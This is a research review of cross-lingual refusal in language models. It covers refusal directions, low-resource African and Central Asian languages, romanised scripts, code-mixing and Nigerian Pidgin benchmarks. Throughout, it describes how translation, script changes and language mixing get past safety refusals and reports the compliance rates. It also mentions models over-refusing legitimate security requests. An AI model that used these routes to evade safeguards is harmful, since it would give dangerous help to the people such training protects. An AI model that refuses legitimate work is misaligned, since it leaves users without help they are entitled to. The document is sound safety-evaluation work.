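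Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poorer separation outside English. English has the highest separation in every model, but Yoruba doesn't fit the explanation well. In Llama and Qwen, its separation is higher than German's, yet both models comply with most harmful Yoruba requests and refuse most German ones. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests forming a compact cluster. The threshold model explains the result more fully, because the silhouette score doesn't measure where the clusters lie relative to the English ones. Language B in the example would have high separation and still fall short of the threshold.

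Strengthening the English direction tests this more directly. In Gemma, it cut compliance to 0% in most languages, but had only a partial effect in Yoruba, where compliance fell from 58% to 28%. Yoruba was the only language of its kind among the 14, so it wasn't clear whether this result was unusual.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments with a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, and three more low-resource languages. These were Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic. The last column gives compliance after strengthening the English refusal direction.

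| | Compliance | Separation | Compliance with stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Belarusian behaves much like language B. The model refuses three quarters of the harmful requests without intervention, and strengthening the refusal direction makes it refuse nearly all the rest. In Bashkir and Tajik, strengthening the direction stopped only a little over half of the requests that had been getting through, almost the same proportion as for Yoruba in Gemma. Ivanova interprets this as a limit on what the English direction can do in languages the model hardly saw in training. That seems right, but compliance still fell by almost 50 percentage points, a large effect for languages in which the model had almost never refused harmful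 requests.

The few refusals that occur in Bashkir and Tajik also seem to use the English mechanism. When Ivanova removed the English direction, compliance rose from 87.9% to 97.7% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 99.1% in Tajik. This means that about four fifths of the refusals disappeared in Bashkir and nearly nine tenths in Tajik.

Directions from other languages did not transfer reliably to English. The Belarusian direction affected English refusal almost as strongly as the English direction did, but removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 5.9%, hardly above normal. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not even reduce refusal in their own languages, which is perhaps to be expected. If a model refuses almost nothing in Bashkir, the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless requests can't contain much about refusal, and mostly reflects other differences between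 the two sets.

At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction is nearly perpendicular to it (cosine −0.01, where 1 would mean parallel). The two line up better at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik lines up best with English around layers 20 to 25. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 would conclude that Bashkir has no trace of the English direction.

The study covers one model. Google's translation system translated the requests, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so the check was weakest for Bashkir. Some of the compliance in Bashkir could come from translations that had lost their harmful meaning.

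### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct them, and also had the speakers write a second version in more natural local terms. They then measured how much of the English signal each language retained:

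retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

This is the quantity in the last column of the invented example. The results for the literal translations were:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

All of the twelve pairings except Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and in six the harmful questions scored slightly lower than the harmless text. Localising the wording made little difference to the Swahili figure in Llama (27.7%), and in every pairing the literal and local versions pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.95. So the unnatural phrasing of translated questions doesn't seem to be what weakens the signal.

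On these numbers, most of the languages resemble language C. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to refusal. The measurements support the claim about routing better than the claim about encoding, because we would also expect a low retained share if the model had not understood the question. The researchers cite a Swahili reply in which they say Mistral plainly understood a harmful request and complied. But according to the note printed with that example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and had limited understanding of the other.

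The retained share also does not reliably predict how the models behave. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to open its reply with one of a list of standard refusals. The average was only about 1%, although this estimate misses refusals phrased differently or in an unexpected language. Hausa had the weakest internal signal overall but the highest probability, 3.6%, while Swahili had 0.2%.

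### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ivanova | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 13, most with plenty of text online | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, with some Yoruba results | Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Twi |
| Models | Several families and sizes | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
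| Layer | Chosen for its effect on refusal | Chosen for its effect on refusal | Layer 16 in every model |
| Harmless text | Same requests in every language | Same requests in every language | Different collections for different languages |
| Changed the activations | Yes | Yes | No |

The results depend a good deal on which languages were tested. The claim that the refusal direction is universal rests on languages in which the models already refuse, and it is weaker for languages in which they don't. The first study showed signs of this in Yoruba, and the results for Bashkir and Tajik confirm it.

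Refusal rates also differ between models given the same requests. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. In Amharic, the rate ranged from 72.7% for Gemma to 4.4% for Qwen. Gemma refuses harmful requests nearly as reliably in Swahili as in English, while Qwen fails to refuse most of them, so a result from one model cannot establish whether refusal transfers to Swahili in general.

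Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) offer a possible reason in *When Safety Speaks a Language*. They broke the same three models' activations in eight languages into simpler components, and looked for those that predicted harmful or harmless replies and those that identified the language. In Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of component overlapped considerably in the later layers, while in Gemma they stayed largely separate. Gemma also refuses best in low-resource languages, perhaps because a change of language disturbs its safety signal less, but three models are too few to be confident of that.

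The choice of layer matters too, as the Bashkir result showed. The signals that Upadhyaya and Sikdar tracked were strongest late in the network, mostly in the last third, while Aziz and colleagues found that removing their direction reduced refusal most at layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. Both findings can be true, because a model may determine whether to refuse in its middle layers and carry the result forward. But they suggest that measuring at a single fixed layer is risky, and layer 16 is well past the most effective layer in Llama.

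The layer can't explain everything, however. In Qwen, layer 16 is next to layer 15, where Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in Amharic and Swahili generally scored above harmless ones. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, was well above one half even in the weakest pairings of model and language, and above 0.85 in most. But Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative shares for both languages in the same model, which means that harmful questions scored lower on average.

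The harmless text is the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took it from existing collections, using safety prompts for English, translated sentences for Twi, and general instructions for the other three languages. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore also includes differences in topic and style, which vary by language and could easily hide a modest safety signal. Amharic words also break into many tokens, which the researchers acknowledge may distort the measurements.

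The opposite bias may affect the other studies. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Aziz and colleagues all used translations of the same English collections, in which the harmless requests are everyday instructions and the harmful ones come from tests of model safety. The two sets differ in topic, and they do so in the same way in every language. A model that detected only the topic of a Yoruba request could therefore seem to detect harm. Harmless requests about dangerous subjects would be a stricter test.

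Measured refusal rates also depend on how the replies are judged. For Gemma in Yoruba, on what should be nearly the same 572 requests, Aziz and colleagues recorded a refusal rate of 66.6%, while Wang and colleagues' compliance figure implies 43.4%. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge the replies, while Wang and colleagues translated them into English and used a specialised classifier. When people checked a sample of GPT-4o mini's judgments, most of its errors were replies wrongly counted as refusals.

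### How far a stronger signal helps

If many languages are like language B, strengthening the signal should restore refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues tested this in six low-resource languages. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, and strengthened the direction only where the classifier detected harm. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. These few examples could hardly have taught the models what harm is, so the models must already have contained much of that information.

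But about a third of the harmful requests still got through, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed nearly all of these requests (94%). In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even with a stronger signal. Amharic was the extreme case, with 84% of harmful requests flagged, yet Qwen answered more than half of all harmful requests in that language. Low scores can't fully explain this, so the threshold model is inadequate, at least in this simple form.

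Some evidence suggests that languages like C exist too. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, strengthened the English direction for every request, harmful or not. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised refusal of harmful requests by about 50 percentage points in both Igala, a Nigerian language, and Hausa. The model then refused only 6% of harmless requests in Igala, but 50% in Hausa, almost as many as the harmful ones. In Arabic, the same change made refusal of harmful requests less likely. This is a small study by one researcher, with 90 to 100 harmful requests per language, and a manual check found that most refusals from the smaller models were statements of uncertainty about the language. Still, the contrast between Igala and Hausa is a reason to doubt any report of restored refusal that counts only harmful requests. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova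 measured the effect of a stronger direction only on harmful requests, so the improvements in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik may also have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

### What this means for the three accounts

The strictest form of the wording account looks wrong, because one direction controls refusal in languages with different scripts and almost no words in common. A weaker version could still be true, in which wording affects how strongly a request activates a shared mechanism. *LASA* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that understanding is largely independent of language while safety training is tied to the dominant languages. Evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing when only the script changes also supports the weaker version.

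These studies found a common mechanism, as the meaning account predicts. The account also predicts that refusal should fail only where comprehension does, but the studies can't show whether this is true because none of them checked whether the model had understood each request. Low separation in Bashkir could mean that the model is poor at recognizing harm in Bashkir, or that it understands the language poorly in general.

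The weak-link account explains the results best overall. It explains why Belarusian refusal recovers almost completely when the signal is stronger, and why scores can distinguish harmful requests even when the model answers them. It explains less about Bashkir, Tajik and Amharic, where the model still fails to refuse many requests when the signal is stronger. The right account may differ by language, with weak links in languages the model handles fairly well and comprehension failures in those it barely handles.

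None of the studies described here tested a creole. Most of the models they tested were fairly small and came out in 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models. The results for Belarusian and Tajik are probably the best available hints about creoles. Each language has a close relative with far more text online, Russian for Belarusian and Persian for Tajik. Belarusian uses the same script as Russian, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic, which hides its similarity to Persian. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 33% in Persian.

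By analogy, Nigerian Pidgin in its English-like spelling might behave like Belarusian, with a signal weaker than in English but usually strong enough. Haitian Creole and Tok Pisin, whose spelling hides their resemblance to French and English, might be closer to Tajik. The comparison is loose because Belarusian also has more text and language tools than Tajik, so either spelling or resources could explain the difference. Testing Haitian Creole would help separate these explanations, since its spelling is unlike French but it has much more text than most creoles.

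## Refusal when script, spelling or language mixture changes and meaning does not

Translating a request from English into Yoruba changes its words, grammar and spelling, so any of these could cause a fall in refusals. Researchers can narrow down the cause by keeping the language the same and changing only the written form. Hindi suits this test because it is normally written in Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters. If a model refuses a Hindi request in Devanagari and answers the same request in Latin letters, the request's meaning can't explain the difference.

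Of the three accounts, only the meaning account rules out such a result when the model has understood both forms, so the test is informative only if researchers also check comprehension.

People routinely write many languages in Latin letters instead of the native script, a practice called romanisation. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised. Romanisation can make text harder for a model to process. In the tokenizer described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), romanised text needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script.

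Models can often connect two scripts of the same language. Serbian is the clearest example because people use its Latin and Cyrillic scripts about equally often. As *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes, a sentence has the same meaning in both scripts but entirely different tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites evidence that the same sentence in different scripts activates many of the same internal features. A model that understands both scripts could still refuse a request in only one of them.

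### Eighteen languages in several forms

*Minionese*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, tested refusal directly in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. The researchers used Google Translate to put 385 harmful requests into 18 languages, then made versions in a different script, in a mixture with English, and in the altered phrasing that repeated machine translation produces. Some of the compliance rates were:

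| Language | Model | Change | Plain translation | Changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Llama | Latin letters | 15% | 99% |
| Korean | Aya | Latin letters | 14% | 98% |
| Yoruba | Qwen | Latin letters | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Qwen | Latin letters | 90% | 0% |
| Yoruba | Llama | Mixed with English | 100% | 82% |
| Zulu | Llama | Mixed with English | 97% | 85% |
| Hindi | Llama | Repeated translation | 15% | 48% |
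| Korean | Aya | Repeated translation | 14% | 51% |

If the Hindi and Korean results are taken at face value, changing the script removed almost all refusal. Mixing a language with English produced moderate to high compliance, whether the language had much or little training text.

The researchers also sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available, from English and Chinese in tier 1 to Yoruba and Guarani in tier 4. They report that refusal dropped sharply between tier 2 (Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese) and tier 3 (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili), from 75% to 31% for Llama and Aya and from 88% to 50% for Qwen.

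These percentages look like shares of language-and-form combinations, not of requests. Four languages in four forms make 16 combinations per tier, and the figures match 12, 5, 14 and 8 out of 16. On this reading, Llama mostly refused in 12 combinations in tier 2 but in only 5 in tier 3. That is a clear drop, but compliance varied within the tier. Llama complied with only 15% of requests in ordinary Hindi, while Qwen complied with 96% in Swahili.

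### Harm that a model registers but does not act on

The researchers then tested whether the models internally represented the harm in requests they answered. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each language. In tiers 1 to 3, the probe's AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, including in Swahili, where the models refused almost nothing. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the late layers, so the information about harm seems to fade.

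Each harmless request in *Minionese* copies the structure and length of a harmful one, with only the harmful phrases replaced. This test is stricter in that respect than those that compared harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions, but the probe could still have learned to detect alarming words. Using a separate probe for each language also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Aziz and colleagues have better evidence that the model uses it, because they detected harm in every language with a single direction, and removing that direction also reduced refusal.

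The probe results support the weak-link account for plain translation, but they can't explain the Hindi result because the published plots don't cover romanised text. *Minionese* argues that romanisation destroys the harm signal before it can trigger refusal. If so, the failure would be closer to a comprehension failure.

### Doubts about the changed-script figures

*Minionese* counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. The researchers excluded incoherent replies, but they checked only language, length and characters. A fluent answer to a question the user never asked would pass, and so would a translation of the request. The 99% for romanised Hindi is therefore a non-refusal rate, and the rate of harmful answers could be far lower. Machine translation adds some uncertainty too.

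The zeros in the table are a bigger problem. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little beyond accents and dots. Yet Qwen's compliance fell from 75% and 90% respectively to 0%. The paper attributes the pattern to script, but a fault in preparing or scoring these versions seems at least as likely. The figures also conflict. Compliance in romanised Yoruba is reported as 0% and as 38 points below English, which would put English at 38%. Romanised Gaelic and Russian could not then be 44 and 48 points below English, as reported.

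The comparison across scripts needs support from other studies before anyone relies on it.

### Arabic and Bangla in Latin letters

An older study checked whether the models understood the requests, which *Minionese* did not do. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in Arabic script and in several Latin-letter forms, then sorted the replies by hand. Arabizi is the informal spelling that young people use in chats, though the version tested left out the usual numerals. The transliteration uses accented letters, as textbooks for learners do.

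| | Refused | Misunderstood | Only translated or converted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 95.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi | 32.3% | 46.4% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 35.8% | 28.7% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3, Arabic script | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3, Arabizi | 60.8% | 32.9% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3, transliteration | 90.2% | 7.1% | 0% | 2.9% |

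The scoring in *Minionese* would put GPT-4's compliance in Arabizi at about 68%, but only 10% of the replies were harmful. Most of the lost refusals became misunderstandings or translations, as the meaning account predicts. But misunderstanding doesn't explain everything, because even among only refusals and harmful replies, the harmful share for GPT-4 rises from under 3% in Arabic script to about a quarter in either Latin form. Some refusals were also accidental, since at least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright, which was unrelated to the harm.

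Both models are now old. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in October 2026 with six newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 1,351 offensive or harmful prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. A reply counted as appropriate if it refused or safely redirected a harmful request, or usefully answered a prompt that was merely offensive. On average, 78.3% of replies were appropriate for Bangla script, 77.0% for mixed text and 68.0% for Latin letters.

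The 10-point fall is much smaller than the 84-point fall for Hindi on Llama, and it varies by model. Gemma 4 lost only 3 points, while Command A+ lost 19. Command A+ did worst on the offensive prompts, where its appropriate replies fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, which suggests that it often didn't understand romanised Bangla. Claude Haiku's score on offensive prompts hardly changed, but its appropriate replies to the most severe requests fell from 92.6% to 81.6%, so at least some of its loss seems to be specific to refusal.

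One contrary result comes from *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that romanisation cut the success rate of attacks from 0.755 to 0.416. But the attacks wrapped harmless tasks in manipulative instructions, and the model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply. A model that misread the text might decline or break the format. Either would lower the success rate, so the result is poor evidence that romanised text makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

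*Script Gap* (2025) tested how well models judged the urgency of real health messages, a task that doesn't involve refusal. Its results were closer to the weak-link account. When messages were romanised, the models recorded the symptoms correctly in their written reasoning, but their final classifications were less reliable, with an average drop in performance of 8.6%.

### Requests translated and adapted by people

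Better translations remove one of the doubts about *Minionese*. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful requests into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Nigerian Pidgin is not among the languages, although data collectors in Nigeria wrote many of the English originals.

The benchmark classifies replies as refusals, harmful answers or deflections (off-topic, incomplete or evasive). The table below gives refusal rates for four of the models. Each cell shows the rate for English, then the average for the African languages.

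| Type of request | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 95% / 77% | 99% / 93% | 98% / 51% | 94% / 88% |
| Adapted to African settings | 74% / 54% | 90% / 82% | 74% / 34% | 78% / 78% |
| Written for African settings | 68% / 53% | 83% / 76% | 71% / 41% | 70% / 71% |
| Same, mixed with English | – / 63% | – / 83% | – / 64% | – / 74% |

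Models refuse the adapted and locally written requests less often, and Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable. But refusal of these requests is lower in English too, so much of the drop comes from the content and not the language. The adapted requests contain new details and are no longer equivalent to the originals. For the locally written set, the researchers discarded requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, and this selection itself lowers refusal rates. Direct translation is a fairer test of language, and the drop in refusal there ranges from 6 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus to 47 for Claude Haiku.

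Across the 16 models in the main results and the first three types of request, refusal fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while deflections, or replies that missed the point, rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Most of the drop in refusals was therefore due to deflections, which were much like GPT-4's replies in Arabizi.

However, those figures rely on GPT-4.1's judgments of which replies were harmful. When three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 replies from five models, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority on only 65%. The speakers rated 25.7% of GPT-5.2's replies as harmful, compared with 9.3% in the automatic results for African languages. The speakers saw only 50 requests per language, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the automatic judge may well have missed many harmful answers.

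### Mixing two languages

Bilingual people often switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. For *TukaBench*, a model drafted code-switched versions of the locally written requests, and bilingual speakers corrected any that sounded unnatural. All four models in the table refused these versions more often than the same requests in an African language alone, at rates within 7 points of the English rate or above it. Deflections fell, and harmful answers became slightly less common.

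Earlier studies found that mixing languages made models less safe. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, combined up to ten languages in their requests and reported 46.7% more successful attacks than with requests in standard English. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), the rate of harmful answers from Microsoft's phi-4 rose from 9.46% to 69.08% when the researchers mixed languages.

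The difference probably depends on what the mixture replaces. Adding other languages to an English request moves it away from the kind of text the model handles best, while adding English to a Yoruba request moves it closer. The *Minionese* results for Yoruba and Zulu fit this explanation, since Llama complied less with the mixture than with plain translation. Natural mixing is also easier to follow than an artificial blend of ten languages.

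### Typos and alarming words

Ordinary misspelling seems to have a modest effect. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added typing errors to English requests and compared the replies of three small models. Among 294 pairs of replies to harmful requests, the decision to refuse changed in 27, with 12 moving towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. A few slips hardly matter, but heavy misspelling, which affected about half of the content words, accounted for most of the changes towards compliance.

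The effects of unfamiliar phrasing and misspelling may also interact. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that models' performance with non-native phrasing or typos alone did not reliably predict their performance with both. The paper measured task performance, not refusal, but its finding may be relevant because messages in a creole often combine unfamiliar grammar with variable spelling and typos.

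Certain words can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. *TukaBench* includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these in English and about 59% in six African languages. These results support a weaker version of the wording account, in which alarming vocabulary makes a model more likely to refuse, whatever the user intends.

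### From changed script to creole spelling

Nigerian Pidgin, Haitian Creole, Tok Pisin and Singlish all normally use Latin letters, so the studies of changed script don't apply to them directly. Writing Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari replaces practically every token, while respelling *because* as *bikos* changes only that word. Spelling variation in a creole should therefore affect refusal less than a change of script does, unless the writer respells most of the sentence.

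Romanised Bangla and Arabizi are closer comparisons because neither has a standard spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) gives an example of a word, shared by Hindi and Urdu, that people romanise in several ways. But the Bangla study used one romanised version of each request, and the Arabic study used fixed rules to convert letters. Both therefore measured the effect of leaving the usual script, without testing whether the choice of informal spelling matters.

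Romanised Hindi also has a well-documented standard form that the model handles better. Nigerian Pidgin has no such form, and the related language the model handles best is English. The results on mixing suggest that Pidgin with English-like spelling should get refusals nearer the English rate than Pidgin spelled by sound, because the model would be more likely to recognise the alarming words and interpret the sentence correctly. There is less room for such a difference in Haitian Creole because most published text uses one spelling system.

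A direct test would present the same Pidgin requests in both spellings, check that the model understood each one, and include harmless requests with similar vocabulary. The WARRI test set pairs two written forms of Pidgin, but for translation. None of the studies of script, spelling or language mixing described here paired written forms of a creole to test refusal.

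## Refusal in Nigerian Pidgin

The best evidence on refusal in any English-based creole comes from an October 2026 study by Anyanwu and colleagues. They sent six models the same 400 harmful requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, and had native speakers score the replies. They concluded that safety training centred on English does not transfer to Nigerian languages. Their results support this conclusion for Yoruba in most of the models, but in Pidgin the models kept most of their refusals.

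### How the study worked

The requests cover hate and abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes, with 100 in each category. The team adapted 172 of them from four public English test sets and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian situations, such as political rumours on WhatsApp. According to the paper, the harmful purpose of every request is explicit, with no role-play or disguise, so a model should recognise it relatively easily.

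For Yoruba, a linguist corrected drafts from Google Translate, but a native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin from scratch, with instructions not to soften them. The Pidgin results therefore reflect one person's choice among the ways of writing the language, and the paper does not describe the spelling the translator used.

Each model received each request as a single message with no examples. Two native speakers per language then scored a 30% sample of 2,160 replies, spread evenly over categories, with 120 for each model in each language. They recorded whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. Software flagged replies containing typical refusal phrases in the three languages, and the annotators confirmed them.

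The study measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators disagreed on whether 34 of 720 Pidgin replies were harmful, an observed agreement of 0.953. If each of them called about 31% of replies harmful, chance agreement would be 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.57, which gives a kappa of about 0.89. The published kappas for individual models range from 0.75 to 0.96 for harm in Pidgin and from 0.67 to 0.89 for comprehension. These are good scores for such subjective judgments.

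Some scoring problems could remain. Annotators agreed perfectly on refusals only because software had already identified them using a list of phrases. Both the software and the annotators could have missed a polite evasion that contained none of those phrases. Each language also had its own pair of annotators, so high agreement within each pair doesn't show whether the English and Pidgin pairs used the same standard for what counts as harmful.

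### English and Pidgin compared

| | Refused, English | Refused, Pidgin | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, English | Understood, Pidgin | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.68 | +0.15 |
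| Qwen3 32B | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.87 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| Aya 101 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.52 | −0.12 |

Averaged over the six models, the refusal rate fell from 0.36 in English to 0.30 in Pidgin, and the harmful-answer rate rose from 0.26 to 0.31. The models differed widely. Gemini behaved almost identically in the two languages, while Llama 3.1 8B refused less than half as often in Pidgin as in English. Aya 101 refused almost nothing in either language. Its harmful-answer rate was lower in Pidgin, but its comprehension was also lower.

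Llama 3.3 70B refused nearly as often in Pidgin as in English, yet its harmful-answer rate almost doubled, so a loss of refusals can explain little of the increase. The model also seems to have given fewer safe replies that weren't refusals, such as ones disputing a stereotype in the request. Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful made up 46% of the total in English but 33% in Pidgin, a difference that counting only refusals would not have shown.

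Qwen3 32B shows a similar pattern. Its refusals fell by 7 percentage points, its harmful answers rose by 15, and the share of its replies that annotators called helpful doubled from 0.34 to 0.69. In English, at least 18% of its replies showed understanding but did not count as refusals, as helpful or as harmful. Some of these may have been refusals that the software missed. If so, Qwen's reported English refusal rate is too low, and its refusals fell more in Pidgin than the table shows.

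The helpfulness scores need some caution, however. Under the guidelines, annotators had to score every refusal as unhelpful, but 69% of Gemini's English replies counted as refusals and 48% as helpful, so at least 17% must have counted as both.

### When a model looks safe because it did not understand

The Yoruba results show how a comprehension failure can pass for safety.

| Yoruba | Refused | Harmful | Understood | Safety gap |
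|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.72 | +0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Aya 101 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.35 |

Qwen3 32B in Yoruba had the lowest rate of harmful answers of any model and language in the study, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused only 1%. Gemini's rate was nearly as low, at 6%, because it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half. Other models produced nonsense. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request over and over, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a greeting.

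GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, understood most of the Yoruba requests, refused almost none and gave harmful answers to 41%. This is a real failure of safety training and the study's strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion.

Poor comprehension can also hide weak refusal in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B's gap of +0.12 looks moderate, but the model understood only half of the Pidgin requests, compared with 82% in English. Dividing harmful answers by understood requests gives 41% in English and 92% in Pidgin. The Pidgin figure is probably too high, because annotators scored harm and comprehension separately, and a reply can be harmful without showing comprehension. In Yoruba, this model's harmful-answer rate is higher than its comprehension rate, perhaps because repeating an abusive request produces abusive text. Still, when the model did understand a Pidgin request, it was probably much more likely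 to give a harmful answer than the gap suggests.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call unhelpful replies of this sort "incidental non-assistance". They tested models in ten African languages, including Yoruba but not Pidgin, on safe and unsafe requests written for the same situations. An AI judge scored how well each reply handled the risk, and separately scored its language. Llama 3.1 8B's risk-handling score fell from 76.0 in English to 32.2 in the African languages, and its language score fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Anyanwu and colleagues, however, found a lower rate of harmful answers from the same model in Yoruba than in English. The results conflict because their measure rewards any harmless reply, while *AfriGuard* requires an appropriate one.

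Testing harmless requests can also reveal the problem. In tests by Lemofouet and colleagues, the Qwen model that refused every harmful Hausa prompt was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless ones. Anyanwu and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so the false refusal rate in Pidgin is unknown.

Safety that comes from poor comprehension may not last. Akinode and colleagues tested xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.3 on locally written harmful requests in Amharic. Evasive or off-topic replies fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, but harmful answers also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%, because the newer model engaged with more of the requests.

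### Which harms get through

The rates for each category combine all six models, so each is an average over about 180 replies.

| | Refused, English | Refused, Pidgin | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, English | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Political manipulation | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
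| Hate and abuse | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Cultural stereotypes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

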